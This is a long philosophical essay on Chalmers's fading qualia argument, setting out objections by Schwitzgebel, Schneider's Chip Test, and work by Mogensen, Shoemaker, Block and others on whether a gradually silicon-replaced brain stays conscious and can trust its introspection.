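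### When the chips are imperfect

So far we have assumed that the chips are perfect copies, so a patient could not report a loss. Schneider thinks real chips might process information faster than neurons, or only crudely copy the small groups of neurons they replace. According to Udell and Schwitzgebel, she holds that chips and brains will certainly differ at a fine enough scale, though they may match at coarser ones. Chips that differ from neurons may send different signals, so a patient could say that part of her visual field had gone.

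From such a report, the surgeons could conclude that the operation had changed something, but not what. The engineers may have built the chip badly, or the material may be incapable of supporting experience. The patient may even still have the experience, if the chip has disturbed only her ability to report it.

Further tests could narrow this down. If she can no longer sort coloured cards, the chip isn't doing the work of the neurons it replaced, and bad engineering is a likely explanation. If she sorts them perfectly but says that she sees no colours, her case would resemble blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can respond correctly to things they say they can't see. Even then, the chip might be sending the wrong signals to whatever produces her reports, and a better chip of the same material might fix this.

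In Big Think's *Artificial You*, Schneider suggests that ten years of failed chips would be strong evidence against the material. But the chips might have failed because nobody can make the material do what neurons do. If so, a chip that did might still support experience. Chalmers could accept ten years of failures without giving up his principle, which covers only functional isomorphs.

Invented numbers can show why a report of no loss is weaker evidence than a report of loss. Suppose the skeptic initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the chip's material can support experience. If it can't, she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the missing experience will affect the chip's signals and make the patient report a loss. The only other cause of such a report is bad engineering, which is equally likely whether or not the material can support experience.

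| Chips | Her estimate after a report of loss | Her estimate after a report of no loss |
|---|---|---|
| New technology, with a 50 percent chance of bad engineering | 45 percent | 56 percent |
| Mature technology, with a 5 percent chance of bad engineering | 17 percent | 56 percent |
| Perfect functional copies | No such report occurs | 50 percent |

With mature technology, for example, a patient has a 5 percent chance of reporting a loss if the chips are suitable and a 24 percent chance if they are unsuitable (the original 20 percent plus 5 percent of the remaining 80). A report of loss therefore counts heavily against the material, because bad engineering has become an unlikely explanation.

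But better engineering doesn't make reports of no loss stronger evidence. They raise the skeptic's estimate only to 56 percent in both cases, because their strength depends on how likely missing experience is to affect what a patient reports. Testing more patients wouldn't help much either. If the lack of experience doesn't affect a chip's signals in one patient, it probably won't in another patient with the same chip.

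Schneider says that a patient who lost something would "probably" notice. If she is right, the 20 percent should be much higher. At 90 percent, a single report of no loss would raise the skeptic's estimate from 50 to 91 percent. An anonymous commenter on *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* holds a view that gives a reason to choose a high figure. The commenter thinks experience is immaterial and affects what the brain does, so the brain would have to register its loss. On this view, a chip that took away experience would probably change the patient's behaviour.

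A high figure would make the Chip Test informative but also less necessary. If missing experience usually disturbs what a brain does, it should disturb rn too. An rn that talked and acted normally would then already be good evidence that silicon supports experience, and the skeptic would have had little reason to distrust its reports. Any reason a high figure gives her to trust ri also applies to rn.

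### Sham chips

Schneider expects deliberately deceptive "sham" chips to be expensive and hard to keep secret, and jokes that only a "zombie dictatorship" would want to use them on people without their knowledge. But she allows that doctors who couldn't restore a patient's visual experience might, out of kindness, give the patient a sham chip so that she wouldn't suffer from missing it. Schneider still proposes a global ban.

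Honest engineers and deceivers would aim for the same signals. If the material can't support experience, the honest engineers will have built a sham by accident, and asking about their intentions won't reveal it. Udell and Schwitzgebel can therefore raise their objection even while assuming that nobody builds sham chips deliberately.

Deception may not always be more expensive, either. In a variation on the iBrain story, Schwitzgebel imagines that the company avoids the cost of trial runs by sedating its customers, predicting what each would have done in the robot, and installing false memories of having done it.

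Schneider wrote her reply in 2016, several years before Udell and Schwitzgebel published their objection, and she doesn't appear to have answered it since. Her remarks on sham chips address the worry that someone might deceive the patient, but they don't explain why the skeptic should believe a patient whose chips were made in good faith.

### What the test could still check

Schwitzgebel (2021), in *New Article (Yay!) on How to Continue to Be Puzzled about Robot/A.I. Consciousness*, calls Schneider's tests "a partial advance" that can help theorists who have the right sort of doubt. Such a theorist might worry, for example, that a replacement brain would behave normally but work very differently inside. Udell and Schwitzgebel mention a brain that relies heavily on feed-forward processing, in which signals travel in one direction from input to output. A human brain also sends many signals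 back to earlier stages.

This difference might be hard to detect from the outside once the whole brain is silicon. It could be easier to detect while the parts are being replaced one at a time, because each chip has to work with living tissue that still relies on return signals. If a chip doesn't send them, the neighbouring neurons may behave abnormally and the patient may notice that something is wrong. A smooth replacement is therefore some evidence that the chips preserve the organization this theorist cares about.

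Udell and Schwitzgebel suggest that supporters of integrated information theory could use the test in this way. But if Tononi and Koch are right that digital parts make consciousness fade, a successful replacement wouldn't show that the patient was still conscious. People who share their view could use the test to find faults in the wiring, but they would have to rely on their theory to judge whether the finished brain had any experience.

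## Does similarity to the final stage undermine trust?

The patient one operation short of rn has one neuron left among about a hundred billion chips, and she describes her experience exactly as rn does. Someone who doubts rn's report can hardly accept hers. But the patient one operation earlier has two neurons left, and the one before that has three, so the skeptic needs to know how far back the doubt should extend.

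### How the doubt spreads

Chalmers doesn't need the patient with one neuron to be right, because any fading would probably be over by then. In the 2024 version of *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, Schwitzgebel therefore works back from her to someone whose experience might still be fading:

1. The skeptic is unsure whether rn is conscious, so she doesn't trust its reports.
2. Choose a stage rj that is late enough for us to assume that if rn has no experience, rj has none either.
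3. To be consistent, the skeptic should doubt rj's reports too.
4. Choose a slightly earlier stage, ri, for which we can't assume this. If rn has no experience, ri might still have some.
5. Since ri is so close to rj, it is unclear why the skeptic should be confident in what ri says. Perhaps ri's experience has faded and ri calls it vivid anyway.

Suppose the surgeons replace the brain in 100 equal operations, and the skeptic thinks any loss would be complete by the 70th. Then r70 can serve as rj and r65 as ri.

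The third step doesn't depend on similarity. If r70 must lack experience whenever rn does, then a skeptic who gives rn a 50 percent chance of having no experience must give r70 at least the same chance. The move from r70 to r65, however, relies only on the two patients being alike. Schwitzgebel appropriately concludes only that the skeptic has no evident reason to be confident that r65 is right, not that r65 is wrong.

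Schwitzgebel also points out that we could start from r0 instead. r0 deserves trust if we set aside general doubts about human introspection, r1 is almost exactly like r0, and r2 is almost exactly like r1. We can extend trust forward from r0 as easily as distrust backward from rn, and he thinks this symmetry makes it unclear where either should stop. That is enough for his purposes, because Chalmers needs the skeptic to trust the patients at the fade-out stages, wherever those are.

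The symmetry isn't perfect, since nearly everyone is sure about r0, whereas the skeptic is unsure about rn. That uncertainty gives her no grounds for thinking that r65 is mistaken. But this difference doesn't help Chalmers much, because he needs her to be confident in the middle stages, and having no reason to disbelieve someone doesn't give her a reason to believe them.

Schwitzgebel concedes that it would be more elegant to treat every stage, including rn, as conscious and right about its experience. But the skeptic suspects that nature may be inelegant in just this respect, so she needs a reason other than elegance to trust rn.

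### Which similarity matters?

The 2022 version of *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* mentions the "substantial architectural similarity" between rn and the late stages. If this means that their parts are connected in the same way and exchange the same signals, it is true, but all the stages share this similarity because they are functional isomorphs of one another. In this respect, r65 is as similar to r0 as it is to rn. The same goes for anything that depends on function, such as how the patients talk and what they seem to remember of life before the surgery.

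The skeptic accepts the same function in r0, so her doubt about rn must come from its material. The narrow principle that Vacchablogga compared with Chalmers's broad one reflects this, since the two differ only in a clause about what a being is made of. Similarity to rn can therefore count against r65 only if it is similarity in material.

Two brains can be alike in how much silicon they contain or in where it is. Suppose that colour experience depends mainly on one small area of the visual cortex, and consider three patients who all say that they see bright red:

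| Patient | Share of silicon | Colour area | Similarity to rn that bears on the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 percent | All chips | High |
| Ben | 10 percent | Untouched | Low |
| Cath | 90 percent | Untouched | Low, if the area produces colour experience by itself |

The skeptic has as much reason to doubt Ann's report of red as rn's, even though Ann is at an early stage. Cath's report may be as good as r0's despite her late stage. These comparisons concern only the area that hosts the experience, not whether the part that does the introspecting is still biological. If colour experience instead depends on the brain as a whole, the share of silicon matters more than its location, and Cath's report becomes the most doubtful of the three.

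This complicates the step from rj to ri. If operations 66 to 70 replaced the colour area, r65 and r70 would differ by only five operations, but one might experience colour while the other didn't. We can infer little from how close two stages are in number until we know what experience depends on. The skeptic doesn't know this, so she can't be sure whether r65 resembles r70 in the way that matters. Schwitzgebel needs only that she can't rule the resemblance out.

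### Small differences and heaps

Neither doubt nor trust can pass undiminished from each patient to the next. If they did, doubt about rn would eventually reach r0, and trust in r0 would reach rn, so the skeptic would give up her doubt without learning anything. Each patient can be very like her neighbours even though the first and last are very different, just as bathwater feels much the same after cooling by one degree, but a hot bath is lukewarm after 20 such changes.

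Trust can also decline gradually. Suppose the skeptic gives rn a 50 percent chance of having no experience. If it has none, she thinks the fading was equally likely to begin at any of the 100 operations. If rn is conscious, she assumes that nobody in the series lost anything. A patient who says that her experience is as vivid as ever is then right if rn is conscious or if the fading hasn't begun yet:

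| Stage | Chance that "as vivid as ever" is true |
|---|---|
| r0 | 100 percent |
| r20 | 90 percent |
| r50 | 75 percent |
| r80 | 60 percent |
| r100 (rn) | 50 percent |

Each operation lowers her trust by half a percentage point, so she never has to treat two neighbouring stages very differently. She can still trust r50 considerably more than rn without naming a point at which patients stop being trustworthy. So similarity to rn doesn't force her to treat the middle stages exactly as she treats rn.

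But this kind of trust is no use to Chalmers. The 75 percent for r50 comes entirely from what the skeptic already thought about rn and about when fading would begin, so she can't use it as new evidence about rn. It also doesn't reflect any confidence that r50 would notice a loss, because she counts every patient whose experience has begun to fade as wrong.

Some people do present gradual replacement as a heap argument. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) sets out the functionalist's case as an induction. Replacing one neuron changes so little that the person's consciousness stays the same, and the surgeons repeat the step until no neurons remain, so the final silicon brain must be conscious. This version doesn't involve introspection, so Schwitzgebel's objection doesn't affect it. But it has the usual flaw of heap arguments. If each operation removed a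 hundred-billionth of a person's experience, these negligible changes would add up to a total loss.

Chalmers allows for gradual fading, so his own argument isn't a heap argument. Mogensen agrees, pointing out that a heap argument needs the premise that if one patient is conscious, so is the next. Chalmers appears to concede that one more chip could take someone from very faint experience to none. Without that premise, he has to rely entirely on the claim about introspection, the one Schwitzgebel attacks.

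Schwitzgebel's argument would itself become a heap argument if he kept repeating the step from rj to ri, but he takes it only once. How much he gains from it depends on how quickly consciousness fades. If all the fading happens between r60 and r70, then r65 is Joe, with about half his experience left. If the fading is spread over operations 30 to 70, then r65 has only a trace of experience, and such a large error about one's experience is least surprising in someone who has almost none. Joe would then be r50. To extend her doubt that far, the skeptic needs more than Joe's closeness to r70, such as the explanation that chips could send misleading signals to whatever does the introspecting.

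### Losing experience piece by piece

All of Joe's experiences are dimmer than r0's. The same overall loss could also occur if some experiences disappeared while others stayed as vivid as before.

In *The partial brain thought experiment*, Mallah imagines removing parts of a brain without replacing them with chips. Something outside the brain sends the remaining parts exactly the signals they would have received, so they work as before. Mallah argues that as the brain gets smaller, its consciousness can neither stay the same nor vanish at a single step, so it must become more and more partial without the brain being able to tell.

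His example is adding 23 and 45. An intact brain thinks, "23 plus 45 equals 68. I didn't need to carry the one." A partial brain thinks, "2_ plus 4_ equals 6_," and is equally satisfied that it didn't need to carry. It knows nothing about adding 3 and 5, but signals from outside lead it to believe that the rest has been taken care of. The part of the sum that remains is perfectly clear to it. Similarly, if the parts that form beliefs about the mind survived and the visual system didn't, the brain would believe that it was seeing.

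Mallah is a functionalist and does not dispute Chalmers's conclusion about silicon. But he notes that committed opponents of functionalism could borrow the idea and say that only the biological part of a patient's brain gives rise to experience. On this view, as surgeons replaced more of her brain, her consciousness would become more partial instead of fainter.

The example supports the view that a brain can fail to notice a large loss, and it assumes nothing about chips. It doesn't refute Chalmers's principle, though, because a partial brain isn't a functional isomorph of a whole one. Chalmers can say that a brain missing its visual system is damaged, and that his principle covers only undamaged brains.

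If loss is piecemeal, whether to trust r50 depends on which experience she is reporting. She may be completely right about her headache even if she is wrong about the colours. Different experiences would fade out at different stages, and colour might fade as early as r10 or as late as r90.

The patient might also lose her beliefs along with her experiences. Mark Bishop proposed replacing the working components of an artificial brain, one by one, with components that merely run through a fixed sequence of states. Each new component does what the old one would have done on this occasion, but it couldn't have responded to anything else. Bishop argued that if consciousness survives Chalmers's surgery, it should survive this too. Chalmers replied that the replacements would gradually destroy the system's beliefs, so no system in the series would be left with a full set of false ones. Mallah points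 out that a skeptic can likewise say that silicon chips may preserve a person's behaviour while gradually destroying her beliefs.

Chalmers has grounds for treating the two cases differently, because Bishop's components change how the system would have responded to other inputs, which is part of its causal organization, and silicon chips don't. So someone who thinks belief depends on causal organization would expect beliefs to survive replacement with silicon chips but not with Bishop's components. But a skeptic who suspects that experience depends on material may suspect that belief does too.

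According to Mogensen, the philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested a different kind of loss, in which Joe's experience has the same quality as r0's but there is less of it, just as there is less pain when one person is hurting than when two are. Joe would then be right to call his red bright. Mogensen objects that Bostrom still has to explain how the series ends. If the quality survives every reduction, rn has it too and is conscious. If it survives until the final operation and then vanishes, the loss is still sudden.

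### When there is no fact of the matter

Mogensen's own proposal, which he illustrates with the bronze statue, avoids both fading and sudden loss. It starts from a biological theory on which an experience simply is a pattern of brain activity, much as water is H2O. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but consisted of some other molecule wouldn't be water, and the same pattern in something other than a brain wouldn't be an experience. He then argues as follows:

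1. The vivid experience that r0 has at the basketball game is a certain pattern of activity across the whole brain. Any different experience would be a different pattern.
2. The chips preserve the overall pattern, so no stage ever has a different one. If a patient has any experience at all, it is r0's.
3. It is vague how much of an active system must consist of neurons for its activity to count as brain activity.
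4. So at some middle stages there is no fact about whether the patient's activity is brain activity, and therefore no fact about whether she has r0's experience.
5. Such a patient definitely has no *other* experience, because she has no other pattern. So there is no fact about whether she is conscious at all.

Nobody sees faded pink, so there is no fading of the kind Chalmers describes. To show that there is no sudden loss either, Mogensen uses a theory of vagueness called supervaluationism. On this theory, a sentence containing a vague word is true if it is true on every reasonable way of making the word precise. Suppose there are five reasonable standards for "brain activity", which require 40, 45, 50, 55 or 60 percent of the original neurons. A patient with 70 percent has r0's experience on every standard, so it is true that she has it, while a patient with 30 percent has it on none, so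 it is false. A patient with 52 percent has it on three of the five, so the claim that she has it is neither true nor false, though we can call it true to a degree of three fifths.

Each standard puts the end of experience at a particular operation, but the operation differs from one standard to another. No sentence of the form "this patient has the experience and the next one doesn't" is true on every standard, so no such sentence is true. Consciousness doesn't vanish at any operation we could name, and the claim that the patient has it gradually becomes less true.

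Mogensen acknowledges that supervaluationists have to accept the sentence "There is *some* operation at which the experience is lost", because it is true on every standard, even though they can't truly say of any operation that it is the one. Only our standards for the word change abruptly, not anything in the patient, although the sentence sounds like it describes a sudden loss.

The skeptic can accept Chalmers's principle about conscious, rational people and still doubt rn. A patient in the vague zone may wrongly insist that she is definitely conscious, but Mogensen sees no special cause for concern, because anyone who takes seriously the possibility that rn is unconscious has already accepted that a system might say such things without being conscious.

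The skeptic then doesn't need a principled reason to trust ri more than rn. She can doubt rn and still trust every definitely conscious patient, because none of those patients has lost anything.

But Mogensen's proposal won't appeal to every skeptic. If experience is just brain activity, it makes sense that where the boundary of brain activity is vague, the boundary of experience is vague too. If experience is instead something extra that brains produce according to a law of nature, as Chalmers believes, it is less clear that the vagueness of "brain activity" implies anything about experience, because the law might depend on something precise.

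### Can consciousness have borderline cases?

Schwitzgebel (2023) argues in *Borderline consciousness* that there are borderline cases of consciousness, whereas many philosophers, including Chalmers, think that a subject is either conscious or not. He says there are only four possibilities: nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, there is a sharp line between conscious and nonconscious systems, or there are borderline cases. He finds the first two hard to believe and thinks that most of their supporters would still face a version of the choice between the last two.

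He rejects a sharp line because most scientific theories tie consciousness to something that comes in degrees. On one family of theories, for instance, a mental state is conscious if enough of the brain has access to the information in it. No theory explains why some exact amount of access should be enough and slightly less should not. Similarly, baldness depends on how much hair a person has, but losing a single hair never turns someone who isn't bald into someone who is.

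A dim or confused experience is still definitely an experience, so it isn't a borderline case of consciousness. Schwitzgebel points out that you can picture a speckled hen without picturing any particular number of speckles. The image is vague, but you are definitely having it. By this standard, Joe isn't a borderline case. If he experiences tepid pink and a distant rumble, he is definitely conscious.

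Critics object that nobody can conceive of a borderline case of consciousness, since anyone who tries to imagine one ends up imagining a definite experience. Schwitzgebel replies in *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021) that it is unfair to demand the definite feel of a state that doesn't definitely feel like anything. The reply seems right. Schwitzgebel also thinks that in one sense borderline consciousness is impossible to remember as well as to imagine. If so, a patient who passed through it during the surgery in Schneider's Chip Test couldn't recall it and warn others, even after the surgeons restored the patient's neurons.

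In his 2024 statement of the fading argument, Schwitzgebel supposes that a barely or borderline conscious patient who claims vivid red experience is wrong. Mogensen thinks a borderline patient who says this is neither right nor wrong, because the only experience she might have is the vivid one. To avoid the massive error that Chalmers finds implausible, Mogensen therefore needs both borderline cases and his second step, which rules out any faint experience in between.

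### If there is a sharp boundary after all

Some philosophers think that vague words have exact boundaries that we can't discover. If they are right, installing one particular chip turns brain activity into something else, and Mogensen's biological theory implies that vivid experience vanishes at that moment. He thinks this is less absurd than Chalmers makes it sound.

Mogensen imagines writing the sentence "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again, pressing more lightly each time, until the pencil leaves no legible mark. As the handwriting fades, the sentence still describes socks of the same bright yellow. Similarly, the brain activity that carries an experience might decay while what the experience presents, such as bright red uniforms, stays exactly the same until the experience is gone.

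This would also explain why Joe notices no change. When people try to attend to their experience of a blue sky, they usually end up attending to the blue of the sky. If introspection mostly reveals what an experience presents, and what Joe's experience presents hasn't changed, he would not find anything missing.

The comparison makes sudden loss easier to understand, but it doesn't fully answer Chalmers. Whether faint marks still count as a sentence depends on how much of the right shape they have, and no law of nature has to change when they stop counting. For someone who identifies experience with brain activity, experience could also be lost without any change in the laws. But Chalmers was objecting to an abrupt jump in the fundamental laws, and someone who thinks experience is more than brain activity would still need one to explain sudden loss.

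The philosophers Sebastián and Martínez have defended sudden loss with an equation instead. In it, H is how vivid a person's experience is, and L is a quantity that falls as the number of active neurons falls. They suppose that H changes over time at the rate LH + H³ − H⁵. When L is 0, H can settle at 1. When L is −0.2, it can settle at about 0.85, and when L is −0.25, at about 0.71. If L drops any further, H can settle only at 0. A gradual loss of neurons would therefore dim the person's experience a little and then suddenly end it.

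Mogensen replies that they give no positive reason to think that vividness obeys such an equation. He adds that H still falls through every value between 0.71 and zero, and that without further assumptions we can't say how quickly. During that period, even if it is very brief, the patient would have faint experience and call it vivid, just as Joe does.

### Why the order of surgery matters to Mogensen

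Mogensen denies that a patient would lose only her sight if surgeons replaced all her visual neurons first, although that might seem to be the result. He holds that the parts of an experience are conscious only as parts of a whole.

Mogensen holds this because experience is unified. When you hear the crowd, see the uniforms and feel a headache all at once, you have one experience that includes all three, not three separate experiences side by side. We should expect this unity if the whole comes first and the parts get their consciousness from it. Mogensen allows that the same headache can continue while the rest of your experience changes, much as a sound wave can pass from air into water. But at every moment the headache has to belong to some conscious whole, just as the wave has to be in some medium.

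Chalmers accepts this view of consciousness, with some caveats, so Mogensen argues that Chalmers can't use the fading argument against biological theories. Someone else could reject the view and say that each part of an experience is conscious by itself. But a leading reason for saying so is Lamme's theory, which suggests that introspection can fail to match experience in healthy people. Accepting that theory would also weaken the fading argument, though for a different reason.

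Mogensen allows that a defender of the fading argument might escape this dilemma, because the philosopher Geoffrey Lee has argued against the priority of the whole without relying on local theories like Lamme's. He also admits that the priority of the whole is the more optional of his two assumptions. A biological theory of consciousness doesn't require it, though such a theory more or less requires vague boundaries.

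### Putting numbers on the conflict

To illustrate what the fading argument achieves without anyone's testimony, suppose the skeptic thinks there is a 0.5 chance that rn has no experience. As before, the patients' reports don't change her estimate.

Chalmers can still ask her how the experience would be lost. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.05 to its vanishing at a single operation and 0.10 to its fading while a rational person is massively wrong about it, and can't think of a third way. If rn has no experience, one of these must have happened, so the probability that rn has none is at most 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, and her three estimates are inconsistent.

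This is valuable, because someone can easily doubt rn without considering what her doubt implies about the middle stages. Chalmers says that his thought experiments make it harder to deny that a silicon isomorph is conscious, and here the skeptic can see what her doubt commits her to. But she can't tell from the sum which estimate to change. She can lower her 0.5 to 0.15, as Chalmers would like, or she can keep the 0.5 and raise the other two until they add up to it, for example to 0.17 for sudden loss and 0.33 for massive error.

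To decide, she should ask where each number came from. If she chose 0.10 because people are generally right about their experience, she was relying on evidence about biological brains. She can't estimate how likely massive error is in someone whose brain is half silicon without considering whether silicon supports experience, which she thought was an even bet. So 0.10 was probably too low. But her 0.5 may also have little support. If it came only from a vague feeling that biology matters, learning what it commits her to is a good reason to lower it somewhat.

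Schwitzgebel concludes that the argument should not move the skeptic. That is right if she already expected chips to mislead introspection and took this into account when she settled on 0.5. It is too strong if she had never thought about Joe and finds him hard to believe in.

A third way of losing experience raises the limit. Suppose she accepts that experience might end in a zone where there is no fact of the matter, and keeps her other two estimates as they were:

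| Sudden loss | Massive error | Vague zone | Highest possible chance that rn has no experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

To stay at 0.5 without changing her first two estimates, she has to give the vague zone a probability of 0.35. She must then be 70 percent confident that if rn has no experience, experience was lost in Mogensen's way. That is a lot of confidence in a proposal that requires a biological theory, vague boundaries and the priority of the whole.

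Not all the other kinds of loss add a third route. Mogensen's handwriting comparison is a reason to raise the estimate for sudden loss. Piecemeal loss counts as massive error because it still leaves the patient badly wrong about what is missing, unless her beliefs disappear along with her experiences.

Even a smaller probability for the vague zone makes a difference. In the 2024 version of his paper, Mogensen concludes that the weaknesses of the fading argument should make us less confident that systems physically very unlike us can be conscious. In this example, if Chalmers had persuaded someone to lower their doubt that the fully replaced brain is conscious from 0.5 to 0.15, giving the vague zone a probability of only 0.10 could raise that doubt to 0.25.

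## Does the same doubt reach an unaltered brain?

People who trust ri usually do so because they trust r0. An ordinary person can tell when she has a headache, and since nothing has gone wrong with ri's thinking, ri can presumably tell too. The skeptic objects that the chips would make ri report a headache whether or not the headache remained. But r0's neurons also produce reports by passing signals along, and rn goes through exactly the same steps. If those steps can produce the report "I have a throbbing headache" when nobody has one, it is unclear why the skeptic should believe r0's reports or her own.

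A reader of the 2022 version of *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* commented, "Maybe we are an rn right now who just think we're an r0." Schwitzgebel's objection doesn't depend on this worry. The worry also doesn't directly support the fading argument, which relies on ordinary people being right about their experience. But it could give the skeptic a reason to abandon her doubt about rn, if keeping it would mean also doubting that she has headaches.

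### Could anyone know that they had experience?

This problem is older than the fading argument. Shoemaker (1975), in *Functionalism and Qualia*, used it to argue against "absent qualia", the possibility that a state could have all the causes and effects of a pain and yet feel like nothing. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Being in pain normally causes you to believe that you feel a certain way.
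2. A state with all the same causes and effects would cause the same belief, even if it felt like nothing.
3. So if such a state is possible, how a pain feels makes no difference to what the pain causes, including what you believe about it.
4. Nobody can know about a feature that makes no difference to anything.
5. But people do know how their pains feel.
6. So such a state is impossible.

Shoemaker thinks that if speech, behavior and introspection are enough evidence of pain in our case, they are enough in rn's. He would therefore not accept a scan showing that rn lacks the neural activity that accompanies our pains as proof that rn's pain is an imitation. We know that this activity accompanies pain in us from what people say and do, and from what each of us notices by introspection, and rn provides evidence of the same kinds.

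If Shoemaker is right, rn must be conscious because r0 is, and we don't need to consider the stages in between. His conclusion is also stronger than Chalmers's, because he thinks absent qualia are logically impossible, while Chalmers thinks only that the laws of nature rule them out.

### The water in a hydraulic computer

Block (1980), in *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?*, agrees that we know how our pains feel and that this knowledge needs a causal connection, but he rejects the third step. A hydraulic computer works by moving fluid through pipes. The fluid makes a difference to how it works, even though an electrical computer could do the same job without any. Similarly, something could imitate a pain without feeling like anything, even though the way our pains feel is crucial to what they cause.

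Block distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse:

- A pain could lose its felt quality and still have all the same effects.
- Something else could have the same effects as a pain without having a felt quality.

If the first claim were true, we couldn't know how our pains feel, but absent qualia require only the second. The two claims are equivalent if a pain is just whatever plays a certain causal role, but this is the functionalist theory that Shoemaker was trying to defend. In his 1981 reply to Block, *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*, Shoemaker agrees that functionalism fails as a general philosophy of mind if absent qualia are possible.

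Block describes a body with a little man in its head, who looks up each response in an enormous table describing your mind and tracks the current state on a blackboard. The body complains of a headache whenever you would. Block thinks one can reasonably suspect that it has no headache, but he doesn't claim to have shown this, and he doesn't expect the example to convince anyone.

We can extend his comparison to the replacement series. Suppose water pressure in the hydraulic computer drives a printer that prints "water pressure normal". If someone drains the water, the printing stops. Now electricians replace the pipes with wires, one at a time, and adjust each wire so that the rest of the machine works as before. When they finish, the machine still prints the message, although it contains no water. The message is now worthless as evidence about water, but that is no reason to doubt the messages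 it printed when water pressure drove the printer.

The skeptic distrusts ri because ri's report would be the same whether or not the experience remained, but this is true only because engineers designed the chips that way. r0 has no such chips. If experience is one of the causes of r0's reports, removing it without replacing it would change them. So the skeptic can accept that r0 and rn go through the same functional steps and still trust only r0.

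This defence also gives her a reason to trust ri about any experience whose brain region has no chips yet. Once chips enter that region, whether early or late in the series, they may be doing whatever the experience no longer does.

The defence shows how r0 could know about his pain even if absent qualia are possible, but it doesn't prove that he does. He can't establish by introspection that his experience causes his reports, because rn would say the same about itself. The defence also works only if experience affects what happens in the brain, which some skeptics deny.

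### The paradox of phenomenal judgment

Many philosophers think that physical causes are enough to explain everything people say. If they are right and experience isn't physical, it seems to play no part in causing what people say. Chalmers illustrates the problem in *Self-Ascription Without Qualia* with "Zombie Dave", a twin of his who has no experience. Zombie Dave attributes experiences to himself by the same mechanisms that Chalmers uses, so we apparently don't need to mention experience to explain why Chalmers says he has it. A chapter of Chalmers's *The Conscious Mind* (1996) is about this "paradox of phenomenal judgment".

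*The paradox of phenomenal judgement and the case against illusionism* uses the paradox to ask how a belief about an experience can be justified, even if true, when the experience played no part in causing it. Illusionists, who hold that consciousness is a kind of illusion, can cite the paradox to support their view. Chalmers takes them seriously and says he would be one if he were a materialist. But he thinks consciousness is real, and that explaining our judgments about it doesn't explain it away.

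Chalmers answers that we are acquainted with our experiences, and says that "it is having the experiences that justifies the beliefs" (quoted in Shiller's *Hidden Qualia*). On this view, a person with a headache has a justification that her zombie twin lacks, although their brains went through the same steps. Chalmers prefers this to saying that introspection is a reliable process, because he thinks we are certain that we are conscious, and we can't be certain that a process is reliable.

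But rn would also claim to be acquainted with its experiences. Macpherson (2010), in *A Disjunctive Theory of Introspection*, explains why this needn't worry r0. A sober person can often tell that she is sober, even though a very drunk person may be unable to tell that he is drunk, because drinking has impaired his judgment. Similarly, r0 may be able to tell that he has experiences even if a being without any couldn't tell that it had none.

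This seems right, but it directly protects only the skeptic's trust in her own introspection. She isn't acquainted with other people's headaches, so she has to reason about them from her own case. Another ordinary person is like her in both function and material, which gives her good grounds to think that person's headaches are real. The fully replaced brain is like her only in function. Partly replaced brains share less of her material as the surgery goes on, so her grounds for thinking their headaches are real get weaker.

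Until the fading is over, a patient is acquainted with whatever experience remains. But she can't tell from this acquaintance how much she has lost, just as she can't tell from judgments that contain an experience.

Macpherson uses a version of the containment view on which people can't judge that they are having a visual experience when they aren't. She thinks patients with Anton's syndrome have no visual experience and make only "pseudo-judgments", which they can't distinguish from real judgments. If Joe had lost his sight but kept his headache, he would likewise be making pseudo-judgments about the players' uniforms. Everything he said about them would be wrong, but he wouldn't be making any false judgment about his experience. So even if Chalmers is right that conscious, rational beings don't make massive errors of this kind, experience could still disappear piece by piece, which the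 fading argument is meant to rule out. Her view gives less support to this possibility if Joe sees pink and calls it red, because he then has a colour experience for a real judgment to contain.

### Could ordinary experience be changing unnoticed?

Acquaintance with your present experience also doesn't guarantee that it is the same as it was a minute ago. Chalmers uses this against the skeptic, arguing that if flipping a switch between neurons and silicon could change someone's experience from red to blue without their noticing, the same thing might be happening to all of us.

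His reason is that evolution would keep the functions of our neurons fairly stable, but there is no evolutionary pressure to stabilize the changing molecular details beneath them. If experience depended on such details, the apple on your desk might alternate between looking red and looking blue without your ever finding out. We normally dismiss this idea because we assume we would notice a large change in our experience. Chalmers says that anyone who accepts an unnoticed change in the switch experiment has given up this assumption.

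The warning applies most clearly to someone who thinks experience depends on details that are always changing. A skeptic may instead think it depends on living neurons, or on the kind of electrochemical signals they use. A neuron that exchanges one carbon atom for another is still a neuron and sends the same kind of signal, so she can expect r0's experience to stay the same without relying on r0 to notice a change. Replacing the neuron with a chip, however, removes what she thinks might matter.

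This answer makes the skeptic's view less attractive in one way. Most people think they know that an apple has looked the same colour for the past minute because they have been watching it. The skeptic has to rely partly on a guess about which biological properties matter, and if the guess is wrong, her experience may be less stable than she thinks. But this problem isn't specific to chips, so it doesn't give her a reason to trust ri.

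Shiller argues that we can't rule out "hidden qualia", experiences that are part of what it is like to be us but that introspection doesn't lead us to form beliefs about. He thinks they're worth taking seriously even if nobody can detect them, though some philosophers may disagree. Our ancestors needed good eyesight, yet we can't see ultraviolet light or tiny objects far away. They probably had even less need to know about every experience they had, so we should expect introspection to have gaps too.

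One possible source is the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which contains a large share of the brain's neurons. It processes information about balance and limb position and helps direct movement. But it has relatively few connections with the parts of the brain that form beliefs, so if it produced experience, we probably wouldn't know. Another possibility is that the two hemispheres, which process much of the same information, produce nearly identical experiences that we can't tell apart.

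Shiller describes five possible kinds of hidden qualia and argues that we probably have at least one of them. If each kind had a 10 percent chance of existing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. However, the five possibilities are not fully independent, because they all rely on his assumption that an experience doesn't consist even partly of a belief about it. If that assumption is false, all five fail.

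Hidden qualia could still be knowable, so Shoemaker's argument doesn't rule them out. Shiller allows that we might learn about them by carefully studying brain scans. They could also affect what the body does without affecting what anyone believes.

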